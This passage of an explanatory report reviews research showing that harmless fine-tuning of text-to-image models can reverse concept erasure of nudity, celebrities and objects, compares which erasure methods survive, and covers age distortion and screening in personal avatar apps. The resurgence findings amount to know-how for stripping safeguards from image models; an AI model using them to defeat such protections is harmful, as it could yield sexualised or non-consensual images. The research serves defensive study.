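Outside pressure may make such information easier to find. Thorn says its contribution to the EU's code of practice for AI helped secure a requirement that companies document how they remove abuse material from training data. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* promises yearly transparency reports from 2025. But signing a set of principles is weak evidence about a particular model. Cretu notes that many companies publicly endorse child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those measures work.

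## How fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training

Filtering training data always misses something, so developers and researchers also use concept erasure, which changes a finished model to stop it drawing a chosen kind of content. Later fine-tuning on harmless pictures can reverse the erasure, sometimes almost completely, and this is called concept resurgence. Developers who build an avatar app on a model with erased concepts therefore can't assume that each customer's fine-tuned copy keeps the protection.

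### What concept erasure changes

*HOSE* (2026), a paper on a new erasure method, separates erasure from safeguards that leave the finished model alone, such as cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and checking finished images. Erasure changes the weights. One widely studied method, ESD, trains the model towards a target built from the original model's own noise estimates:

ε_target = ε_base(x_t, ∅, t) − k · [ε_base(x_t, c_e, t) − ε_base(x_t, ∅, t)]

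Here c_e is the name of the unwanted concept in numerical form, ∅ is an empty prompt, and k is a positive number. The bracket is what the name adds to the picture, so the target points away from it. Training continues until the model's estimate for that name is close to the target. A related method, SDD, in effect sets k to zero, so the name has no more influence than an empty prompt.

UCE, a third method, calculates new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers without a training run, so that the model treats a specific name as a more general one. After such an edit, "golden retriever" might produce any dog.

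None of these methods has to remove the model's knowledge of what the content looks like. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) erased the concept of golf balls from a model with a version of ESD that changes only cross-attention. Golf balls came back after later tuning, and the researchers' attempts to harden the model did not delay this. They explain that this version of ESD breaks the link between the word and the picture but leaves the visual knowledge in other layers. Later tuning only has to repair the link, which takes much less training than learning to draw a golf ball.

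### Tuning on harmless pictures

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on three sets of cartoon-style pictures. They had checked that the pictures showed no nudity and that the captions contained no harmful words. They then used a detector to count generated images with exposed body parts, both for explicit or suggestive prompts and for ordinary prompts that should never produce such images.

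| Erasure method | Weights changed | Explicit or suggestive prompts, before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) | Ordinary prompts, before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | All | 11.5 | 27.4 | 1 | 7.7 |
| ESD | LoRA | 4.5 | 17.1 | 2 | 4.7 |
| SDD | All | 4.3 | 24.8 | 0 | 3.3 |
| SDD | LoRA | 3.7 | 29.1 | 1 | 10.3 |
| None | – | 56.5 | 50.8 | 14 | 15.7 |

The figures after tuning are averages over the three picture sets. In each of the first four rows, the erasure and the later tuning changed the same kind of weights.

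Tuning with a LoRA removed part of ESD's protection. The rate rose from 4.5% to 17.1%, which was still only a third of the rate for the model with no erasure.

The results for ordinary prompts are more relevant to people who never asked for such images. These rates also rose, but from very low levels. Kim and colleagues warn that small differences mean little because the detector sometimes flags round objects such as balls. The increase from 2% to 4.7% could therefore be partly noise, though the increase from 1% to 10.3% is harder to dismiss.

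In the last row, the rate for the model with no erasure rose from 14% to an average of 15.7% on ordinary prompts, though it fell slightly with two of the three picture sets. So in this experiment, harmless tuning mainly weakened an existing safeguard and did little to make an unprotected model worse.

Stopping early, the usual remedy for overtraining, may not preserve a model's safety training. Kim and colleagues found that flagged images increased early in training, before the model had properly learned the cartoon style. An early checkpoint can therefore have lost some of its protection while still producing poor likenesses of the subject.

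In an experiment closer to how personal models are made, Kim and colleagues used DreamBooth to train a LoRA on five pictures of sneakers, on top of an erased model. The LoRA relearned some of the erased content. They tested it with an explicit prompt and without the safeguard in place, so the result doesn't show how often an erased model would produce such content in normal use. They also report that tuning an erased model on one person's face could lead to nude images of that person. This finding is the most relevant to personal models, but they withheld the results for ethical reasons and so give no figure.

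In a harmless example, Kim and colleagues asked FLUX.1 [dev] for portraits signed by the artist. Only 3% of its pictures had a signature, but after fine-tuning on pictures without signatures, 25% did. The researchers think fine-tuning brought back something the developer had suppressed. The cartoon style of the tuning pictures may instead have made signatures more likely, because artists often sign such drawings. Black Forest Labs has not published how it made the model safe, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Explicit images also became more common after fine-tuning, but the paper gives no rate for them.

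### Erased content on unrelated prompts

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. They erased 100 celebrities, one film superhero, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), or a group of unsafe themes. They then fine-tuned each model on other images from the same category, such as pictures of different celebrities after erasing the original 100.

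The table gives the percentage of generated images in which a classifier found the erased content, before and after tuning. The unsafe themes were violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, so the last column is not evidence about nudity.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
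| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Some of the erasures had hardly worked even before tuning. With UCE, 64.9% of the images already contained unsafe themes, and that share barely changed after tuning. SDD has no result for unsafe themes because that erasure left the model unable to draw anything properly. The celebrity results are the clearest. They are also the closest to personal models because the later training used faces. They suggest that tuning a base model on photographs of someone else could bring back a public figure the developer had erased.

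In the object tests, erased content also appeared when the prompt asked for something else. One model with cars erased could still draw aeroplanes, but after fine-tuning it drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental concept resurgence. ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE were vulnerable to it in at least one test, whereas SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff were not. UCE did very well when the researchers prompted for the erased objects by name, so a test that uses only those names can miss this fault.

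Incidental resurgence is the closest measured parallel to an unrequested image from an avatar app. However, the researchers observed it with objects and did not test whether erased nudity also returns when someone asks for a business portrait.

### Results across model families

Both studies worked mainly with early versions of Stable Diffusion. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, a benchmark of safety after harmless tuning, compared eleven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a few of them on newer models. Their training sets had between 1,000 and 50,000 pictures, far more than a personal model uses. They scored how well each safeguard survived with

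R = 1 / (1 + exp(h_after − h_before))

where h is the percentage of harmful images, including violent as well as sexual ones. If tuning changes nothing, the exponential is 1 and R is 0.5. A lower score means the model became less safe, and a higher score means it became safer.

Under this formula, the paper's scores look milder than the frequent breakdowns it describes. Seven of the eleven methods scored above 0.5 after all the weights of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 models were tuned on ordinary captioned photographs. The lowest score, 0.149 for a method called FMN, corresponds to an increase of only 1.7 percentage points in harmful images.

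However, some of the published scores are impossible under the formula. SalUn began with 0.2% harmful images. Even if that fell to zero, its score would be only 0.55, but the published score is 0.726. MACE's score has the same problem. The ranking of the methods may still be useful, but the scores can't be converted into reliable rates.

The newer models gave similar rankings. These are the scores of the two methods that Alam and colleagues tested on all five base models, again after tuning on ordinary photographs:

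| Base model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.684 | 0.942 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.688 | 0.937 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.603 | 0.861 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.559 | 0.850 |
| FLUX | 0.682 | 0.910 |

UCE scored higher than ESD on every model. With another kind of harmless training data, ESD's average score fell to about 0.3 on all five models, while UCE's stayed above 0.5. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX still had the weakness despite their transformer designs.

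The loss of safety can be hard to notice because the pictures often improve at the same time. Four methods scored below 0.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after tuning on ordinary photographs. Yet with all four, the tuned model's images came closer to real photographs on a standard quality measure and matched their prompts better. A developer who checked only likeness, sharpness and prompt match would have thought the tuning had gone well.

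### Why harmless training can bring content back

Fine-tuning can change a model's output for erased content for the same reason it can change the output for unrelated prompts. If the erased content's vectors overlap at all with those of the words in the new captions, training on those captions changes the output for that content, even though none of the training pictures shows it.

This explains why the output changes, but not why it should change back. Let L_tune be the loss on the new photographs and L_erase the loss that the erasure reduced. One small tuning step changes L_erase by approximately

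−η · (∇L_tune · ∇L_erase)

where ∇ marks a gradient and η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and L_erase rises, so the erasure weakens. (Aladawi and colleagues print this condition with the opposite sign.)

A plausible reason the gradients conflict is that erasure often makes a model slightly worse at ordinary pictures, and moving the weights partway back towards the original model can repair that. Kim and colleagues suggest that this movement happens first, which would explain why flagged images appeared before the cartoon style. The photographs do not counteract this movement, because a training set without the erased content does not penalise the model for regaining the ability to draw it.

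Suriyakumar and colleagues studied the overlap mathematically in a simplified diffusion model that consists of one matrix. They assumed perfect erasure and proved that

‖P_C ∇L_t‖ ≥ 2 · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · √γ

P_C keeps only the part of the gradient that affects the erased concept, and γ measures how much the new training's directions overlap with that concept. If γ is above zero, training necessarily pushes the weights in the erased directions. A second result shows that a small push can move the weights far in directions where the training images vary little.

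The researchers conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever there is any overlap. Their inequality supports a weaker claim, because γ is the smallest overlap among the training directions. If one direction has no overlap with the erased concept, γ is zero and the inequality doesn't guarantee any resurgence. The simplified model is also linear, and the researchers leave open whether the result extends to real networks. The overlap argument explains well how resurgence can happen, but it can't predict how much of the erased content will return in a particular personal model.

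### Whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues found that LoRA could be especially harmful to a safeguard, while Alam and colleagues found it safer with most methods. Much of the disagreement may come from where the safeguard was stored.

Kim and colleagues used the erasure method ESD on a model, then measured how often a classifier judged its images unsafe before and after fine-tuning on new pictures. When both the erasure and the tuning changed all the weights, the rate rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. When the erasure changed all the weights but the tuning used a LoRA, the rate barely changed, going from 9.2% to 8.9%. When both steps used a LoRA, it rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. In this comparison, tuning with a LoRA therefore raised the rate only when the erasure had also used a LoRA.

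Alam and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for all eleven methods. LoRA preserved safety better for six, worse for four and equally well for one. But the LoRA runs made only one to three passes through the data, instead of 10 to 20, so part of the advantage may come from less training. Lower ranks also helped. With ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score was 0.867 at rank 16 and 0.981 at rank 4.

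Two studies of UCE had conflicting results. Alam and colleagues gave it a lower score after LoRA tuning (0.819) than after full tuning (0.942). Suriyakumar and colleagues found no resurgence of the erased concept after LoRA tuning and a small resurgence after full tuning.

If the base model's safeguard is in its main weights, the balance of evidence favours training a small LoRA over full fine-tuning. That evidence does not justify skipping a safety test, especially since neither study tested training on photographs of one person.

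### Keeping the safeguard out of training

Kim and colleagues propose a repair called Modular LoRA, which keeps the safeguard separate so that later training can't undo it. It has three steps:

1. The developer trains the safeguard as a LoRA, ΔW_safe, on the base model's weights W.
2. The software takes the safeguard off and trains a second LoRA, ΔW_person, on the new pictures.
3. The software puts the safeguard back before anyone generates images.

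The finished model then uses

W′ = W + ΔW_safe + ΔW_person

In ordinary fine-tuning, the safeguard is already in place while the second LoRA trains, so the second LoRA can lower its loss partly by cancelling the safeguard. It can't do this if the safeguard is absent during training.

After tuning on the three cartoon sets, the ESD model with Modular LoRA produced flagged images for 6.1% of explicit or suggestive prompts, compared with 17.1% after standard LoRA tuning. For SDD, the rates were 1.8% with Modular LoRA and 29.1% with standard LoRA. On ordinary prompts, the ESD model's rate averaged 2%, the same as before tuning.

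Kim and colleagues also checked whether Modular LoRA interferes with DreamBooth. Likeness was 0.735 with Modular LoRA and 0.731 with full fine-tuning, and prompt match was 0.238 and 0.240 respectively. These scores measure the quality of DreamBooth models. The safety rates come from the cartoon experiments, and no one has published a rate of unwanted images for a person-tuned model with Modular LoRA.

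The method suits a company that trains and runs its customers' models on its own servers, because the company can make sure the safeguard is attached whenever a model generates an image, including previews during training. It offers less protection when people download the weights, because they might leave out the safeguard LoRA by mistake. The two LoRAs can also interfere with each other when their updates are added together, so the company still has to test the combination.

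### Erasure methods that held up better

A developer can also choose an erasure method that is harder to undo. UCE kept the erased celebrities below 1% in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests. RECE, a refinement of UCE, had the highest robustness score in *SPQR* after full tuning on ordinary photographs, at 0.980. (The text of *SPQR* gives RECE's overall score, which also counts image quality and prompt match, as 0.608, but its results table says 0.956.)

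Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE lasts because it redirects the concept's name inside cross-attention in a single calculated edit. This suits concepts closely tied to a name better than content that many different words can suggest, or that a model adds when the prompt doesn't mention it. Aladawi and colleagues also found that UCE could fail at the start. Their UCE model still drew recognisable golf balls 80% of the time after the erasure. A high score after fine-tuning is therefore useful only if the erasure worked to begin with.

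Another option is to harden a model after erasing the concept. Aladawi and colleagues choose harmless subjects that look like the erased one, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and record how each layer responds to them. They then train the model for 100 more steps, removing the part of each update that would affect those responses. This takes about six minutes.

After later tuning of an ESD model with Van Gogh's style erased, a classifier recognised the style at a peak rate of 71.4% without hardening and 28.6% with it. Hardening delayed the return of golf balls in one ESD model but did not prevent it. The restriction applies only during those 100 steps, so it does not limit what a user's later training can change. The researchers did not test nudity or tuning on a person.

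An older method, Meta-Unlearning, simulates later fine-tuning while it erases the concept, and makes related harmless concepts break down if someone tries to bring the erased one back. According to Aladawi and colleagues, who developed the competing approach, Meta-Unlearning takes about two hours and can't distinguish a malicious user from a legitimate one. In an avatar app, it could therefore damage the portraits of a customer who has done nothing wrong.

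ResAlign (2025) was designed to resist later fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues cite it but do not include it among their eleven methods, so it has no score to compare with those of UCE or RECE.

The developer can also run the erasure again after tuning. In a preliminary test, Alam and colleagues found that this recovered 86% of the original safety level with RECE, 81% with ESD and 60% with FMN. With personal models, the developer would have to repeat the erasure for every customer, then check again that the model could still reproduce the customer's likeness.

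### Safeguards for newer models

Many erasure methods edit the separate cross-attention layers in older Stable Diffusion models, but FLUX.1 has no such layers. *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard designed for FLUX.1. The safeguard finds the parts of the attention layers that respond most strongly to unsafe content and measures how closely each query and key vector matches that content. It then rotates the matching part of the vector, using a larger angle for a closer match. On a standard set of explicit prompts, it reduced the rate of unsafe images from 10.3% to 7.0%.

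*TEA* (2026) instead retrains only the text encoder, which takes a few seconds. The image network stays frozen, so it keeps whatever it had learned about the unwanted content. If someone then trains the text encoder on a new person, they change the same weights that hold the safeguard. A LoRA on the image network alone would leave those weights untouched, but it could still change how the network responds to the text encoder's output.

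In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by having it generate images and rewarding the safer ones. The share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. The model's score for following prompts that combine several objects also rose, from 42.08% to 47.83%.

The figures for SafeRoPE and SafeDiffusion-R1 come from models without any personal tuning, so they can't show whether either safeguard would survive training on a customer's photographs. A developer who adopts either one would need to tune the protected model on photographs of several consenting adults and compare its rate of unwanted images before and after.

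## Why generated people come out younger or older than the subject

A safeguard against nudity does not keep a generated person's age accurate. Some of Lensa's customers complained that their avatars looked too young, but nobody measured by how much. Later research on tuned and untuned models points to four causes: photographs all taken in one period of the subject's life, words that imply an age, the base model's default ages, and reference-photograph methods that copy the age in the photograph. These causes can have opposite effects, so the same personal model can make its subject look too old in one picture and too young in the next.

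Making the subject look younger is very serious when the model also sexualises its outputs, because an adult's portrait can then become a sexualised image of someone who looks under age. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found both tendencies in pictures posted on a model-sharing site, where pictures of women showed a narrower and younger range of ages than those of men and were more often rated not safe for work.

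### Photographs from one period of life

If the subject is the same age in every photograph, that age becomes part of what the trigger word stands for, just as the green jacket did. Qi, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when someone then asks for a different age (*MyTimeMachine*, 2024). They took FADING, a diffusion-based method that edits a photograph to change its subject's age, and tuned it with DreamBooth on photographs of celebrities. The table gives the average gap, in years, between the requested age and the age an age estimator assigned to the result.

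| Ages in the training photographs | Requested ages, in ten-year steps | FADING alone | FADING with DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 | 0–70 | 8.9 | 25.9 |
| 30–70 | 0–70 | 8.9 | 23.0 |
| 20–40 | 40–100 | 7.6 | 20.2 |

The result was similar for five people who were not celebrities, with the age error rising from 13.1 to 20.9 years. Likeness improved at the same time, going from 0.72 to 0.78 for requested ages between 50 and 70 after training on photographs from that age range.

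Qi and colleagues attribute the errors to overfitting. They report that when the requested age lies outside the range of the photographs, the face stays at the nearest edge of that range. Their averages suggest a less consistent pattern. A model trained on ages 20 to 40 and stuck at 40 would miss the seven requests from 40 to 100 by 30 years on average. The measured error was 20.2, so the faces did age somewhat past 40. With photographs from 30 to 70, a model that failed only below 30 would have an average error of 7.5 years, but the measured error was 23.0. Tuning had presumably weakened control over age inside the trained range too.

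This is the best evidence for any of the four causes in models tuned on real people, but it comes from photo editing. Each edit began with a real photograph of the person at 70 or 40, which may have kept the result near that age. A personal model that generates a new scene starts from noise, so its errors could be smaller.

MyTimeMachine, the researchers' own method, combines a general ageing model with a small network trained on the person's photographs. For ages outside the photographs' range, it adds a loss

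L = d(y_personal, y_general)

where y_personal is the personalised picture, y_general is the general model's picture for the same age, and d measures how far apart they are. The general model therefore takes over where the photographs run out, much as drift correction ties a tuned model to its base. In a test on one actor, adding this loss cut the age error from 17.9 to 11.0 years and left likeness at 0.65. The method runs on StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator, and nobody has shown the same gain in a diffusion model tuned with DreamBooth.

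### Asking for age 40 with photographs from 60 to 65

Suppose a man has 15 photographs of himself, all taken between the ages of 60 and 65, and wants a portrait of himself at 40. The trigger word has only ever appeared with a face of about 62, while the words "40-year-old" pull towards what the base model learned from other people. As a rough illustration, let

apparent age = w · 62.5 + (1 − w) · 40

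where w is the trigger word's share of the influence. If w is 0.8, he comes out at 58. Real networks don't average ages this neatly, but the formula shows why a correct prompt can still give a wrong age.

Lowering the adapter strength should reduce w, but it also weakens his likeness. Once the likeness is gone, the model draws a different man. If the stated age also has little effect, that man will probably be in his twenties or thirties, because base models favour those ages. The portrait can therefore go from too old to too young without ever being a good likeness of him at 40.

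Even a portrait that looks exactly 40 would be a guess, since the model was trained on no photographs of the subject at that age. A few photographs from around that age would help more than any change to the settings. But if he also wants portraits of himself as he is now, the model may blend the two faces. Training a separate model for each period would avoid that.

### What age captions achieved

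Captions that state the subject's age should help the model separate age from identity. In *SelfAge*, Ito, Endo and Kanamori (2025) captioned three reference photographs of each of 20 people, ten men and ten women, with the person's age. They added 594 pictures of other people, with ages assigned by an estimator, to teach the model how faces age in general. They trained a LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used it to edit further photographs of the same 20 people.

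The average age error was 11.3 years, against 14.8 for FADING. Those figures cover ten requested ages, half of them below 18. For the five adult ages (25, 35, 45, 60 and 80), the averages work out at 10.1 years, against 12.5 for FADING. An older method, SAM, had a smaller average error on the adult ages, 8.5 years, but its pictures looked much less like the subjects.

Ito and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. The averages below cover the five adult ages. Face distance measures how much the edited face differs from the original according to a face-recognition network, so lower is better.

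| Version | Age error (years) | Face distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.1 | 0.072 |
| No reference photographs | 10.0 | 0.082 |
| No ages in the reference captions | 10.0 | 0.082 |
| General pictures without the refined age labels | 10.2 | 0.081 |
| Whole network tuned instead of a LoRA | 9.1 | 0.265 |
| Age phrase without hyphens | 11.2 | 0.082 |

Age captions and reference photographs each slightly improved likeness but did not affect age accuracy. Using a LoRA preserved the face but reduced age accuracy by about a year.

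Only a change in wording clearly improved the table's results for adult ages. Ito and colleagues wrote "35-year-old" with hyphens and applied the edit to the whole phrase, whereas FADING had applied it to the number and the noun for the person. At 35, the error fell from 15.1 to 11.7 years. Across all ten ages there was no gain, because results for some of the younger ages got worse.

The small gains in likeness are also open to doubt. SelfAge measures the face distance between the result and the original photograph, which shows the person at their original age. Face-recognition networks are sensitive to age, as Qi and colleagues point out, so this kind of score favours methods that change the face little. Qi and colleagues instead compared their results with real photographs of the person near the requested age. Some of SelfAge's gain in likeness may come from weaker editing.

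The experiment also doesn't show how much the 594 general pictures contributed, because Ito and colleagues relabelled them but never left them out.

Age captions are still worth writing, since they take almost no effort. They help most when the photographs span several ages, because a model can't easily separate an age that appears in every caption from the trigger word.

### Words that imply an age

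The noun in a prompt can affect apparent age more than the number given for age. For requested ages of 65 and over, Ito and colleagues replaced "man" or "woman" with "elderly", and the error at 80 fell from 10.6 to 7.1 years, but face distance rose from 0.094 to 0.128. In rare cases the person's gender changed, probably because "elderly" doesn't specify one.

Class words can also make the subject look younger. "Girl" is a bad class word for an adult woman because it ties the trigger word to pictures of children. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites earlier research showing that people use words like "girls" for women at work more than they use such words for men. An automatic captioning tool trained on web text may reproduce this usage, so it is worth searching the captions for "girl" and replacing it with "woman".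 No study has measured how far a class word shifts apparent age in a personal model.

Emotion words in a prompt can change how old the generated person looks. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 faces with eight untuned models, using one short portrait prompt and changing only the emotion. With no emotion in the prompt, 80.3% of the faces looked 20 to 39 and 7.5% looked 40 to 59. When the prompt asked for an angry person, the shares were 40.4% and 53.8%. A user who asks a personal model for a stern portrait may get a face that looks older than the subject.

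### Default ages in base models

The prompts without an emotion also show most clearly what a base model draws when nobody states an age. In six of Wei and colleagues' eight models, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39. One model mostly drew teenage-looking faces, which makes it unsuitable for adult portraits unless something else controls the age. Of the eight rarest combinations of age, gender and race, seven were of people over 60 and five were of women.

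Wei and colleagues estimated ages with a classifier that placed 73% of real faces in the correct age group across three test sets. When it was wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring group, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large majority of young adults.

It is harder to say whether women's default age is lower than men's. Prompts that leave gender open are poorly suited to the question, because a model may draw hardly any women or hardly any men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used such prompts to collect 3,200 pictures from two commercial models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. Gemini produced more women than men, and GPT did the reverse.

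*The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) found signs of ageing in 15.6% of the women and 29.8% of the men in generated pictures of people at work. The pictures date from spring 2024 and came from two generators. The mix of generators may explain part of the gap, because about 80% of the women were from Ideogram and two-thirds of the men were from DALL·E 3. If DALL·E 3 drew older people in general, the men would look older overall even if neither tool treated women and men differently.

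Prompts that state both age and gender allow a cleaner comparison. In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) ran 12,960 such prompts through each of three models, with ages from 10 to 78. According to one of their two estimators, FLUX.1 [dev] made men 2.18 years older than requested and women 0.66 years older, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 made men 0.26 years too young and women 1.10 years too young. Relative to the requested age, women came out roughly a year younger than men in both models. The difference is small, and some of it may come from the estimator, which Novikov and colleagues say is more accurate for men.

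Any such gap probably comes from the web images that base models learn from. Guilbeault and colleagues examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women were younger than men on every platform. Where the celebrities' true ages were known, the gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb and 5.35 years in Google Images. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. The researchers did not test image generators.

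Untuned models follow a stated age fairly well. In Novikov and colleagues' tests, the average error was between 3 and 5.3 years, depending on the model and the estimator, and was generally larger for older people. The images reflected differences between decades better than differences of a few years. With FLUX.1 [dev], the correlation between requested and estimated age was only 0.20 for requested ages in the thirties.

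Base models have well-documented default ages, and stating an age in the prompt largely overrides them. Personal models follow prompts less closely, so they may fall back on these defaults more often, though this is only an inference.

Older subjects may also lose more of their likeness. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preserved identity less well on older faces and made more unrequested changes to them. Qwen-Edit was the exception on identity and did worse on younger faces.

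### Ages copied from a reference photograph

Methods that read a reference photograph can't overtrain on it, but they can copy the age it shows. In *AgeBooth*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used three of these methods to generate portraits at stated ages from randomly chosen celebrity photographs, then repeated the test with their own add-on, also called AgeBooth. The table gives the average estimated age of the portraits.

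| Method | Asked for 45 | Asked for 45, with AgeBooth | Asked for 75 | Asked for 75, with AgeBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 22.3 | 29.1 | 37.8 | 50.9 |
| PuLID | 40.8 | 43.7 | 50.4 | 78.8 |
| InfiniteYou | 41.0 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 51.8 |

InstantID made people who should have been 45 look 22. InfiniteYou's average was much closer, at 41, because errors in both directions partly cancelled out. Its individual portraits still missed the requested age by 16.5 years on average.

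These figures show that the methods often didn't follow the stated age, but not what determined the age instead. Zhu and colleagues attribute the ages to copying from the photograph, but they don't report the subjects' ages in the photographs, and a base model that tends to generate young adults would also produce low averages.

A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence of copying. Zhu and colleagues varied s, the number in the IP-Adapter formula that sets how strongly the photograph influences the picture. In PuLID, a value of 0.1 gave too weak a likeness, while 0.5 brought in wrinkles and beards from the reference, so they settled on 0.3. The result rests on a visual comparison of a few pictures.

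AgeBooth trains one LoRA on about 30 pictures of young people and another on about 30 pictures of old people, then blends the two to match the requested age. The young people were aged 10 to 20. An app for adults has no reason to include minors and could use people in their twenties instead, although nobody has tested how well the blend would then work.

Stronger evidence of copying comes from photo restoration. In *TimeWeaver*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired degraded photographs of 100 people, using clear photographs of them at other ages as references. Five earlier methods that used a reference had age errors of 12.8 to 22.5 years, compared with 10.7 to 12.3 years for three methods that used none. Since the references were supposed to make the result more accurate, the obvious explanation is that these methods copied age from them. But in a test on 20 public figures, two of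 the five did no worse than the best method without a reference, so methods differ in how much they copy age.

TimeWeaver gives more weight to the eyes, nose, mouth, eyebrows and ears in the reference and less to the skin, where age shows most. This reduced the age error from 10.43 to 8.25 years, with a small drop in likeness from 0.711 to 0.701.

It also strengthens the stated age while generating the picture. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with a caption that gives the age (c_age) and once with a plain caption (c), and adjusts the picture using the difference:

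ε_θ(x_t, c_age, t) − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)

Whatever the two estimates share, including most of the person's identity, cancels out. Without this guidance, the age error rose to 14.43 years and likeness fell to 0.677. Likeness and age control therefore don't always conflict. In this test, the researchers compared the result with a real photograph of the person at the right age, and a face of the wrong age matched less well.

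An editing tool could instead fix the age afterwards. Song and colleagues tried this on the output of FaceMe, the method with the 22.5-year error, and concluded that editing failed to correct the age. But in their figures, FADING reduced the error to 8.05 years, slightly better than TimeWeaver, although likeness dropped from 0.648 to 0.584.

### Keeping apparent ages adult and accurate

Every photograph in the training set should show the subject as an adult. Lensa's rules required this, but a journalist was still able to upload pictures from her childhood, so an app has to check the photographs. Anyone preparing a set should also crop out any children in the background or leave the picture out.

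Recording the subject's age in each photograph, based on the date it was taken, also helps the user check whether the set covers the age they want, write age captions, and judge whether a finished portrait looks too young. A wide spread of ages isn't enough by itself. In Qi and colleagues' tests, extending the age range of the photographs from 50–70 to 30–70 only reduced DreamBooth's error from 25.9 to 23.0 years.

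The general pictures used for prior preservation need a deliberate mix of ages. If a base model generates 200 of them from a bare class word, about 161 will look 20 to 39 and only 15 will look 40 to 59, based on the average rates Wei and colleagues found. Training on that set reinforces the model's tendency to generate young adults. Asking for equal numbers in each decade of adult life should give a better balance, because untuned models follow stated ages reasonably well. Everyone in the pictures should be clothed, and starting at age 25 leaves some margin for error. SelfAge's general pictures also covered a balanced range of ages, but they included children, whom a model of an adult doesn't need. No published test compares a balanced adult set with an unbalanced one, so the case for balance is an inference from how prior preservation works.

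Some pictures will come out too young even if all of this goes well. Novikov and colleagues found that 2% to 3% of pictures from FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5, without personal tuning, looked more than 11 years younger than requested. At that rate, an order of 100 portraits would include two or three such pictures. An error of that size makes a 25-year-old look like a child.

An app should therefore check each picture before the customer sees it and discard any in which the person looks underage, whatever the prompt said and however old the subject really is. The cut-off needs to be well above 18 because age estimators can be wrong by several years. If several pictures from one model fail, the developer should also withdraw that checkpoint and look for the cause in the photographs, the captions or the base model.

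## Screening photographs, prompts and finished images

An avatar or headshot service can run several checks, ending with an age check on each finished picture. Suppose a woman uploads 15 photographs of herself and orders 100 business portraits. Before training, the service can confirm that she is an adult, that the photographs show her, and that none of them contains nudity or a minor. It can then check the prompts, steer the model away from sexual content during generation, and run classifiers on the finished pictures.

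Prompt checks cannot catch sexualised or age-shifted images that the user did not ask for, because the prompts are harmless. Checks on the training photographs can remove some causes, such as childhood pictures, but they happen before the personal model exists. Only steering during generation and classifiers on finished images act on the generated image.

### Proof of age and identity

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), part of a continuing series of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several ways to confirm that someone is old enough for a service. A person can inspect a government identity document, or the service can rely on a payment card that banks issue only to adults. Software can also match the customer's face to a photograph from an earlier age check, or estimate age from the face alone.

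Age estimation uses one photograph to estimate how old a person is, while face recognition compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. A personal-model service needs both, because an adult customer could still upload photographs of somebody else. The service can check for this by comparing the uploads with a selfie taken on the spot. If a customer wants portraits of her husband, he would have to take the selfie himself and agree to the training.

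The selfie is useful only if the camera is pointed at a live person, so it needs a separate liveness check. According to slides from NIST, its tests do not cover liveness or fallback checks, so its accuracy figures apply only to the estimator, not to a whole sign-up process.

An identity document proves the customer's age today, but not her age in each of the 15 photographs. The journalist who gave Lensa pictures from her childhood, for example, was an adult uploading photographs of herself. The service therefore has to check every photograph separately.

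### Age checks on the uploaded photographs

An age estimator is a network trained on faces of known age. Its usual score is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. The best algorithm in the August 2025 edition of Hanaoka and colleagues' report had a mean absolute error of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 in immigration-office photographs.

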